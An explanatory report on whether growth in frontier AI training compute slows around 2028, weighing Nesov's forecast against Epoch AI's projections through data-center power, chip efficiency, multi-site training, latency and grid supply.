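# Limits to scaling AI training compute around 2028

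## What is being scaled, and why 2028

Large language models are programs that learn from text and other data. Since about 2020, their developers have improved them in large part by training them with more computing power. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold each year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a running set of statistics from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Growth at this pace takes more chips, electricity and money every year. Some analysts expect this pace to end around 2028, when a single training site would draw several gigawatts and cost over a hundred billion dollars. Others see no firm obstacle before 2030. How long this growth lasts will affect how fast language models improve in the 2030s.

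### Compute and the stages of training

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds.

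Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a convenient example because its details are public. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, figures that Epoch AI used in its 2024 report on the limits of scaling. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time (6.2 million seconds). The run used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

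A training system is the chips, network, buildings and power supply that work together on one training run, whether at one site or several. Its speed is measured in FLOP/s. A developer can also increase training compute by running the same system for longer, so growth figures for training compute and system speed can differ.

Training compute conventionally covers only a model's final training run. Epoch AI uses the term this way and notes that experiments require additional compute. It put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI infers that final runs account for a minority of such spending, based on evidence that followed the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A model's training compute is therefore a poor guide to its developer's total spending.

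Training begins with pretraining, in which the model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training. One method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code with tests, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model for users. It has grown in importance with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and so use far more computation per question.

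### The scaling law

Developers measure pretraining by its loss, a number that falls as the model assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next. In experiments, loss falls as a power of training compute, provided that model size and data grow together:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent α is small. Suppose the removable part of the loss is 1.00 at 10²⁵ FLOP and each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 10% (α ≈ 0.046). It then falls to 0.90 at 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.81 at 10²⁷ and 0.73 at 10²⁸. The last step takes a hundred times as much additional compute as the first and reduces the loss by 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the first.

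Each equal proportional gain therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so steady improvement from added compute requires compute to grow exponentially. A tenfold increase takes about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year, but almost seven years if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

It is less obvious why loss should keep falling after trillions of tokens. One reader gave the standard explanation in the comments on Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), the essay on the forum LessWrong that set out the 2028 claim. The world contains an enormous number of individually rare things, and a model trained on trillions of tokens has still learned poorly those that appear once in a hundred billion. Once it has learned those well, it can learn even rarer ones. Another reader pointed out that the usual scaling laws assume fresh samples from an unchanging mix of data, whereas developers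 probably use their best data first.

The formula covers how well a model predicts text, not how much a given fall in loss improves its skill at programming or science. Public arguments about whether scaling has "hit a wall" often confuse the two. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, distinguishes several meanings of the phrase. The scaling law itself might fail, though the report found little public evidence for this. The law might hold while results on practical tasks disappoint. Or both might hold up while each further step becomes harder to finance and supply, a possibility the report found compelling.

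Those who argued that scaling still worked cited GPT-4.5, an unusually large OpenAI model of early 2025, as their main evidence on practical tasks. It scored about 20% higher than its predecessor GPT-4o on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, when the trend across many models was 14% for each tenfold increase in compute. This comparison is only as reliable as the guesses about how much compute each model used. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, points the other way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI had pretrained it on more data than any model before it, yet assessments did not rate it much above smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. If so, Grok 4 doesn't contradict the scaling law, which compares models built by the same method, but it does show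 that size alone guarantees little.

### How fast training compute has grown

Estimates of the growth rate depend on the period and the choice of models. The fivefold figure is for frontier language models since 2020, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. For notable AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives a rate of 4.4 times a year. A fair summary of both estimates is four to five times a year.

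Epoch AI also split the growth since 2018 into three factors. The shares in the last column are calculated from the logarithms of the median rates, because the factors multiply.

| Factor | Median growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | about 27% |

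The three medians multiply to about 3.6, below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one of the factors. Better use of each chip may have contributed perhaps another factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had figures for it.

Run length cannot grow for long. A developer that starts a very long run commits to the chips and methods available at the time, and a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI modelled this trade-off and concluded that runs longer than about nine months are not worth it. On trend, frontier runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. They may have stopped short of it, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. Without longer runs, the other two factors would increase training compute by only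 about 2.4 times a year at their historical rates, so developers would have to add chips faster to stay on trend.

Chip speed can keep improving for longer, at a modest rate. A theoretical analysis that Epoch AI cites leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement, which would take more than a decade at the pace since 2018. The computing power a fixed budget can buy depends on price-performance, measured in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. Epoch AI finds that price-performance has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, though it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

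The remaining factor is the number of chips, which has contributed most and depends directly on spending. Leading developers have expanded faster than the world's supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI warns that once they hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more on total production. The combined computing power of newly sold AI chips now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

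According to figures in *AI in 2030*, a single frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity in 2025, and that capacity was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. If runs stop getting longer and training compute still grows fourfold a year, one run would need about 40% of all AI capacity by 2030. Epoch AI guessed in its 2024 report that the best-resourced company could put about 26% of US AI data-center capacity into one run. Unless chip production accelerates, growth in the compute used for single runs will probably fall below trend around the end of the decade.

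It is hard to tell from outside whether the trend held in 2026. There seem to be no reliable public estimates of training compute for that year's leading closed models, whose developers don't publish the details. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models. For GPT-4.5 it estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Nesov, working from the likely hardware, estimated possibly 3 × 10²⁶. The difference between the two estimates is about equal to a year of growth on trend.

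Growth is also uneven from model to model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Data centers are easier to observe than training runs, and their capacity has kept growing. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3 times a year.

### The 2028 claim and the opposing view

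Nesov considers the speed of the largest training systems, leaving aside how long they run. He estimates that this speed rises about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times a year, mostly because of larger budgets. If this growth continued, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considers implausible. Once budgets stop growing, speed would increase only through better price-performance, at about 1.4 times a year. Training systems would have become roughly 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. The forecast assumes that AI has not become a transformative commercial success by then and that no new method, whether a stronger form of RLVR or something unforeseen, has changed the outlook for scaling.

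The near-term part of this projection has held up reasonably well. Nesov expected a system of about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The largest known data center that year, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, though its chips may not all be used for one training run. The projection to 2050 is far more speculative. It requires a 2,000-fold gain in price-performance, while the theoretical analysis mentioned above supports 50-fold better chips. That figure is a lower bound, and chips can also become cheaper without becoming faster, but growth after 2030 could be even slower than Nesov assumes.

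Epoch AI has made the case for continued growth twice. In 2024 its researchers asked whether training compute could feasibly grow fourfold a year through 2030, and estimated the largest run that each of four technical constraints would permit. They concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, were likely possible by 2030. They expected power to limit runs first, followed by chip manufacturing, data and latency. Latency is a constraint because training steps must run one after another and each takes a minimum amount of time. It would cap runs only at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more, which is too high to matter for 2028. The report did not address whether anyone would pay for such runs.

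A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI forecast that training compute would probably keep growing four to five times a year and reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. This time the researchers also considered investment, which they called the largest uncertainty. They judged existing spending plans enough to sustain the trend until at least 2028. Bengio and colleagues likewise consider growth at current rates technically feasible until around 2030, but add that companies may cut back sharply if their investments fail to produce revenue.

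The two sides therefore disagree more about what investors will do after 2028 than about engineering. Their figures for 2030 are nearly the same. Nesov's on-trend system of 2028 could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and two more years of growth at 1.4 times a year would bring that to about 10²⁹, which is also Epoch AI's figure with no slowdown. The figures match despite his slower growth rate because he starts from a higher level. He estimates that the largest system of 2026 could do a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least ten times what Epoch AI's 2030 figure implies for that year if growth is four to five times a year. The growth rate in the years before and after 2030 would settle the dispute, but a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would not, because it fits both forecasts.

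A compute slowdown means a fall in the yearly growth rate of training compute, which would still increase. On Nesov's figures, training systems would keep getting 40% faster every year after the break. The claim that models would then improve more slowly needs further premises about algorithms, RLVR and inference compute, because progress doesn't always track training compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a developer that kept expanding its runs after exhausting its good data might gain little from them. Even if slower compute growth does slow progress, the effect could be delayed. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028*, who accepted the argument about compute, expected obviously slower progress only around 2031 or 2032 if compute growth slows greatly by 2029. He reasoned that developers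 need time to learn how to use much larger runs, and that research on a fixed stock of chips runs out of good ideas only gradually.

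## How much power a training run needs

Every FLOP takes energy, and a site can run only as many chips as its power supply allows. Training compute is therefore the product of four factors:

C = P × e × u × t

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the power supply in watts, e is peak FLOP/s per watt, u is utilisation, the share of the system's peak speed (P × e) reached in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and runs probably cannot get much longer, so lasting growth in training compute has to come from more power or more efficient chips.

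### Worked examples

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but running one in a data center takes about twice that, because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and the building needs cooling. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of chip clusters, multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82 to cover the other equipment, which gives about 1.27 kilowatts (kW), and then adds cooling and electrical losses. If these add 20%, the total is about 1.5 kW per chip. This may be slightly low. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis supplied 139 megawatts (MW) to its computing equipment in September 2024, when it had 100,000 H100s, or 1.39 kW per chip before cooling.

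Published figures for a data center's power can differ because some give IT power and others give site power. IT power covers the chips, servers and network. Site power also includes cooling and losses, and is 20–50% higher. At Stargate Shackelford, a planned OpenAI site in Texas, the developer Vantage reports 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts site power at about 2 GW. Companies often announce site power, and the figure is often for a planned final size that may be years away.

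A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 150 MW of site power, at 1.5 kW per chip. Its peak speed is 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 6.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt. *Slowdown After 2028* assumes 40% utilisation for 3.5 months (9.2 million seconds). Under those assumptions, the cluster can train a model with about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Nesov's estimate for GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about eight times the power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares six estimates of site power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settles on 147 MW, or about 1.2 GW for all eight buildings. Nesov estimates that the site would provide 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, based on 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, which works out to 9.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt. At the same utilisation and run length, a training run there could use 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

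A 5 GW system with the same efficiency as Abilene would reach 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and could train a model with 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With Rubin chips, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, it might reach about 10²² FLOP/s and 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A site's power capacity is a poor guide to its training compute unless one also knows which chips it will hold.

### Nesov's 2028 system in gigawatts

Nesov bases his forecast on a series of training systems two years apart. The speeds below are his. The power for 2022 is calculated the same way as for the H100, using 400 watts for each A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100.

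| Year | Training system | Peak speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | Site power | FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, used for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 21 MW | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | 150 MW | 6.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 2026 | Abilene | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.2 GW | 9.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 2028 | System on trend | 1.5 × 10²² | depends on the chips | depends on the chips |

Increased site power contributed a factor of nearly 60 to the growth between 2022 and 2026, while improved efficiency contributed a factor of only 2.7. If efficiency keeps improving at that pace, almost all further growth will have to come from larger power supplies.

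The power needed in 2028 also depends on the number format, because chips work faster with shorter numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nesov counts 16-bit operations. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs now use that format. It measures data centers in H100-equivalents, dividing a site's total 8-bit speed by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A million H100-equivalents is therefore about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 8-bit, or about 10²¹ in 16-bit if the site's chips lose half their speed in that format, as the H100 does.

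This conversion gives the site power needed for 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. The Rubin rows use the projection in Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* for Meta's largest planned data center, which is 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 8-bit on 1,632 MW of IT power. They add 20% for cooling and losses. The rows with yearly gains start from Abilene and apply Epoch AI's estimates of 26% a year for a broad set of chips and 40% a year for leading AI chips.

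| Assumption for 2028 | FLOP/s per watt | Site power for 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Same efficiency as Abilene | 0.9 × 10¹² | 16 GW |
| Efficiency up 26% a year | 1.5 × 10¹² | 10 GW |
| Efficiency up 40% a year | 1.8 × 10¹² | 8 GW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10¹² | 7 GW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 4.2 × 10¹² | 3.6 GW |

Under Nesov's assumptions, the most plausible figure is about 7 GW. This figure depends on Rubin chips running half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit. That ratio is uncertain because a chip designer can put most of the speed improvement into the shorter formats. If Rubin's 16-bit speed were a quarter of its 8-bit speed, the system would need 14 GW.

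The 3.6 GW figure includes the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training as growth, but that switch doubles a developer's FLOP/s only once, without any new hardware. Counting the whole series in 8-bit doubles the on-trend speed for 2028 to 3 × 10²² FLOP/s, and the system again needs about 7 GW.

Nesov later remarked that a 5 GW training system in 2028 would be on trend. With Rubin chips, 5 GW gives about 70% of his 16-bit figure, so it matches the series only roughly. It is closer to what his budget allows, since $140 billion would buy 4.7 GW at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of site power. He added that no 5 GW system seemed to be on the way, so he expected growth to slow in two stages, first probably after 2026 and again after 2028 to 2030, when funding mostly stops growing.

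### What developers are building

The first stage of that forecast can be checked against satellite images, permits and company statements. Abilene has turned out close to Nesov's estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put Abilene at 1.02 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, or about 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit. SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 is larger.

The single-site record for IT power has grown more slowly than computing capacity, which has grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the power record has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7 for the annual rate. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives an efficiency gain of about 1.4-fold a year, in line with the 40% annual gain for leading chips. Both trends rest on few data points, and the one for power uses six records, two of which the same Amazon site set by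 exceeding its own earlier record.

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to then return to trend, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents at QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta Hyperion in Louisiana in January 2028.

Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Hyperion to 4.14 million. At the end of October it cut its figure for Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million to 2.25 million, because it now expects the site to hold many Blackwell chips and fewer Rubin chips. The changelog lists no change in the site's power, so the site would have 39% less computing capacity for the same power. Forecasts of computing capacity therefore depend on which chips a company can get, which satellite images cannot show in advance.

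The table lists the largest sites by Epoch AI's estimates, including planned sizes from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. All power figures are IT power.

| Site | Capacity in late 2026 | Planned capacity | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.48 million H100-equivalents, 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1.02 million, 824 MW | at planned size | – |
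| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 0.82 million, 1,037 MW | 1.7 million, 1,925 MW | March 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | under construction | 2.25 million | late 2027 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | under construction | 4.14 million, 1,632 MW | January 2028 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 0.45 million, 369 MW (July) | 4.53 million, 2,263 MW | second quarter of 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | under construction | 1,750 MW | 2028 |

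These plans are below trend. Epoch AI's trend line for computing capacity, extended to 2028, puts the record at about 5.3 million H100-equivalents in January and about 8 million by May. Hyperion would reach nearly 80% of the January figure, and Fairwater Wisconsin a little over half of the May figure. The three sites that would set records in 2028 are also each estimated to have about half the power that the trend predicts. When Epoch AI fitted past and planned sites together, growth in power fell from 2.3 to 1.5 times a year where the plans begin. Epoch AI called this weak evidence of a slowdown.

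That caution is warranted because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, and the fastest projects go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A site that breaks ground in early 2027 could therefore still open before the end of 2028. Planned sites can also open late. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected 3.3 GW at the Wisconsin site by late 2027. That figure was apparently site power, so it isn't directly comparable with the newer 2,263 MW, but the completion date has slipped by about half a year.

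Some announced capacities are far above the figures in the table. Meta says its Hyperion cluster will have 5 GW of capacity once complete, but Epoch AI has so far found no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will reach that. The data center there has requested 1.8 GW from the grid.

The planned sites suggest that the first stage of the slowdown will be moderate. Fairwater Wisconsin's 4.53 million H100-equivalents would provide about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit, or 30% of Nesov's on-trend figure for 2028. From Colossus 2 in late 2026 to Fairwater in mid-2028, the largest site's computing power would grow a little more than twofold a year. That is between the 3.55-fold growth in his series and the 1.4-fold growth he expects once budgets stop rising.

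### Projections for 2030

Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US nonprofit, projected in their white paper *Scaling Intelligence* that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Their starting point is the formula above, written in growth rates:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

The forecast was that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year and chip efficiency would keep improving on trend. Run length would grow by only 10–20% a year, down from 26–50% in the past, because many runs already exceeded 100 days and developers want to release new models quickly. At mid-range values, with compute growing 4.5-fold a year, chip efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, power would have to grow 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.8-fold a year.

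A second method extends the historical trend in the power of training clusters, which had grown 2.2-fold a year. The estimates differ because developers could respond in two ways once they can no longer lengthen their runs. They might build larger systems to keep training compute on trend, which would push power towards 16 GW, or accept slower growth in compute, which would keep power near the lower end of the range. The projection doesn't model in detail whether anyone can supply this much electricity.

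Pilz and co-authors projected 9 GW for 2030 without assuming anything about future training compute. They collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, perhaps 10–20% of the world's capacity. Their summary, republished by Human Progress, reports that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. Five years of doubling multiplies power by 32, so 9 GW in 2030 implies about 280 MW in 2025. This matches the 278 MW that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 1 early that year.

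Both projections are extrapolations, and construction data now offer a better starting point. Fairwater Wisconsin's planned IT power corresponds to at least 2.7 GW of site power in mid-2028. If the record for a single site then grew at the slower rate of 1.5 times a year, it would reach about 6 GW in mid-2030. At 2.3 times a year, it would reach about 14 GW. A single site therefore seems easily able to reach the low end of the range, provided that companies keep building. Reaching 9 GW would require growth of 1.8 times a year after 2028, and reaching 16 GW would require slightly faster growth than in the past two years. A run could also use several sites, so that no single site would need to be so large.

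### Splitting one run between sites

Whether it is practical to split a training run across sites depends on what the chips exchange. In large runs, developers divide the chips into groups, each holding a full copy of the model. Within a group, the chips exchange intermediate results many times for every batch of text. Even a delay of a few milliseconds each time would leave the chips idle for most of the run, so a group has to stay on one site.

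The groups need to communicate much less with one another. Each group processes its own share of the batch and calculates a gradient, which contains one number for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). That number gives the direction and size of the parameter's adjustment. The groups then average their gradients, update their copies of the model in the same way and begin the next step. A developer can place groups at different sites if the link between them is fast enough to carry the gradients.

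A rough calculation gives the bandwidth needed between two sites. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and Meta found about 40 tokens per parameter to be the best ratio for Llama 3.1 405B. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would train a model with about 4 trillion parameters on 160 trillion tokens. If each step covers 100 million tokens, the run has 1.6 million steps, and each step lasts 5.6 seconds in a 3.5-month run. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is about 8 terabytes, or 66 terabits, so two sites that exchange it during every step need about 12 terabits per second in each direction.

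Existing technology can meet that requirement. One pair of optical fibres can carry roughly 20 terabits per second over long distances, and a cable contains many pairs. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, needs more bandwidth because the sites have to exchange gradients for all its parameters. If such a model used an eighth of its parameters at a time, the same run would need about 90 terabits per second, which five fibre pairs could carry.

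If the batch size and run length are fixed, the bandwidth needed grows in proportion to training compute. With 100 times as much compute, the model is about 10 times as large and must take 10 times as many steps in the same period. Nesov's run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would need about 150 terabits per second for an ordinary model and over 1,000 for the MoE model. The larger figure would take more than 50 fibre pairs. Laying these over long distances would be a serious construction project, but a small one compared with building a training system that costs over a hundred billion dollars. Developers can also let each site take several steps between exchanges, which reduces the traffic proportionally, though the model may learn somewhat less from each token.

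Google DeepMind has already trained models across several data center campuses, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated high-capacity network, Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported. Still, in June 2026 Epoch AI described multi-campus clusters as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale. It is not yet known how well they work with several gigawatts at each campus.

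Linking sites could bring a developer much closer to Nesov's trend, but two sites may not be enough. Fairwater Wisconsin at its planned size and Fairwater Atlanta at its current size would together have 5.3 million H100-equivalents, or 35% of his 16-bit figure for 2028. OpenAI has larger plans for its Stargate sites in Abilene, New Mexico and Shackelford, which at full size would together have about 4 GW of IT power and more than 5 GW of site power. They would match the size Nesov called on trend if all three were complete in 2028 and OpenAI used them for a single run.

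A developer with 5 GW in total probably wouldn't use all of it for one training run, because it also has users to serve and research to run. Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that AI power demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Companies can also divide a single data center among several users and workloads, as Epoch AI notes. The sizes in the table are therefore upper limits on what each site could contribute to one run.

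### The latency limit

Distance itself hardly matters at this scale. Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 1,000 kilometres apart, so a signal in optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel there and back, which is negligible when a training step takes several seconds.

Latency becomes a problem when the steps, which have to run one after another, get much shorter. Larger runs use more tokens and so need more steps, unless the developer puts more tokens into each. With the assumptions above (40 tokens per parameter, 100 million tokens per step and 3.5 months), the time available for one step shrinks as follows:

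| Training compute | Number of steps | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.6 million | 5.6 seconds |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5.8 million | 1.6 seconds |
| 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 45 million | 0.2 seconds |

More chips can speed up the calculations within a step, but messages still take time to travel between them. Each step has to pass through every layer of the model and back again. With 100 layers, a step of 0.2 seconds leaves one millisecond per layer in each direction for the chips to calculate, exchange results and wait for one another. The last row corresponds to the lower end of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the latency limit.

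Larger batches would raise the limit, but beyond a certain size, the extra examples in a batch mostly repeat what the others provide, so the model learns less from each token. Longer runs would also help, but not by much, because a run can last only about nine months.

Nesov's on-trend run for 2028 would use one-sixtieth of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Training compute would reach 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP about three years later if it kept growing 3.55-fold a year, and about twelve years later if growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year. Latency could therefore begin to constrain training runs in the early 2030s, but only if the slowdown Nesov predicts does not happen.

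## Whether the electricity can be supplied

Nesov's trend implies a training system that draws roughly 5 to 10 GW in 2028. Whether a developer can power one depends on how much electricity the world generates, whether a grid can deliver several gigawatts to one site, and how soon it can do so. Connecting a large site can take years even in a country with plenty of power plants.

### Generation, connection and timing

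Total electricity generation is unlikely to be the limit. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency projected that data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand, up from 485 TWh in 2025. A 10 GW system running at full power for 3.5 months would use 26 TWh, less than 0.1% of the world's yearly demand.

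Such a run would also use only a small share of the world's data center capacity. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts current capacity at 120 GW and projects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

| Compared with | Capacity | Share that a 5–10 GW run would use |
|---|---|---|
| All data centers in 2026 | 120 GW | 4–8% |
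| All data centers at the end of 2030 | 240 GW | 2–4% |
| AI capacity added by then | 90 GW | 6–11% |

Supplying this power at one site is much harder. Colossus 2, the largest known site, has about 1.2 GW of IT power. Record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 GW, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* (2026), so a single 10 GW site there would add more than a tenth to it. Even if the state had enough power plants, the grid would need new lines and transformers to carry that load. Worldwide, the IEA counts more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in grid queues, according to Energize's *Rising electricity demand exposes global grid investment shortfall*. That total includes wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centers.

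*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the wait for a grid connection has reached 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on data centers. A site that joined one of these queues at the end of 2026 would get power between 2033 and 2036, although a fast developer can build the data center in under two years. The size of a training run in 2028 is therefore limited by how much power developers can bring to a few sites by then.

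### Ways to get power

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a training run. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for a 5 GW run of 3.5 months would cost about $1 billion, less than 1% of the price of Nesov's 2028 system. Developers can afford to pay more for power they can get early, so they choose between sources mainly by how soon each can supply it.

**Grid connection.** A developer applies to the grid operator, which studies whether its lines and power plants can carry the new load. The developer and the utility then agree on upgrades and who pays for them, the utility builds them, and the operator approves switching the site on. Waiting for equipment can take as long as the paperwork. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several large manufacturers have sold out their main product lines for three to four years, and that suppliers quote waits of three to five years for one small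 component of large transformers. New factories take two to three years to build. Developers increasingly pay for the upgrades. In Texas, a contract that regulators' staff proposed in November 2026 would charge them the full cost of their connection facilities, plus a nonrefundable contribution to the transmission network.

**On-site gas.** A developer can avoid the queue by generating its own power, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2. On-site plants have to be larger than the load they serve, because generators sometimes fail and the load varies. The IEA puts the extra capacity at 30–70%, so a 5 GW site would need 6.5 to 8.5 GW of generators. If these cost $2.5 billion per gigawatt, they would add $16–21 billion to a site that costs about $150 billion.

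Gas turbines are scarce, with orders up 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to power data centers at scale. It expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers worldwide by 2030, so one 5 GW site would need about a fifth to a third of the total. But by August 2026, US developers alone had planned about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to data centers, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the *World Energy Outlook*. That figure may include plants that would feed the grid. As of April, developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects that the IEA tracked by satellite.

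**Batteries and flexible demand.** Batteries typically store only a few hours of supply, but they can shorten the wait for a grid connection. Utilities build their networks for the hours of highest demand, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. A developer that agrees to draw less power in the busiest hours can sometimes connect before the utility has finished all its upgrades. During those hours, the site can run on batteries or generators, or pause training and later resume from a saved copy of the model. Pausing for 100 hours a year would reduce its computing time by about 1%.

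The IEA recommends such flexible connections and expects data centers to install 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. The world added about 110 GW of battery storage in 2025 (Razzouk, 2026, *Global 2025 power demand rose as EV, data centers grew, IEA says*), so battery supply should not be a serious obstacle. The rules are more likely to be the bottleneck, because utilities have to offer flexible contracts and developers have to accept interruptions to very expensive hardware.

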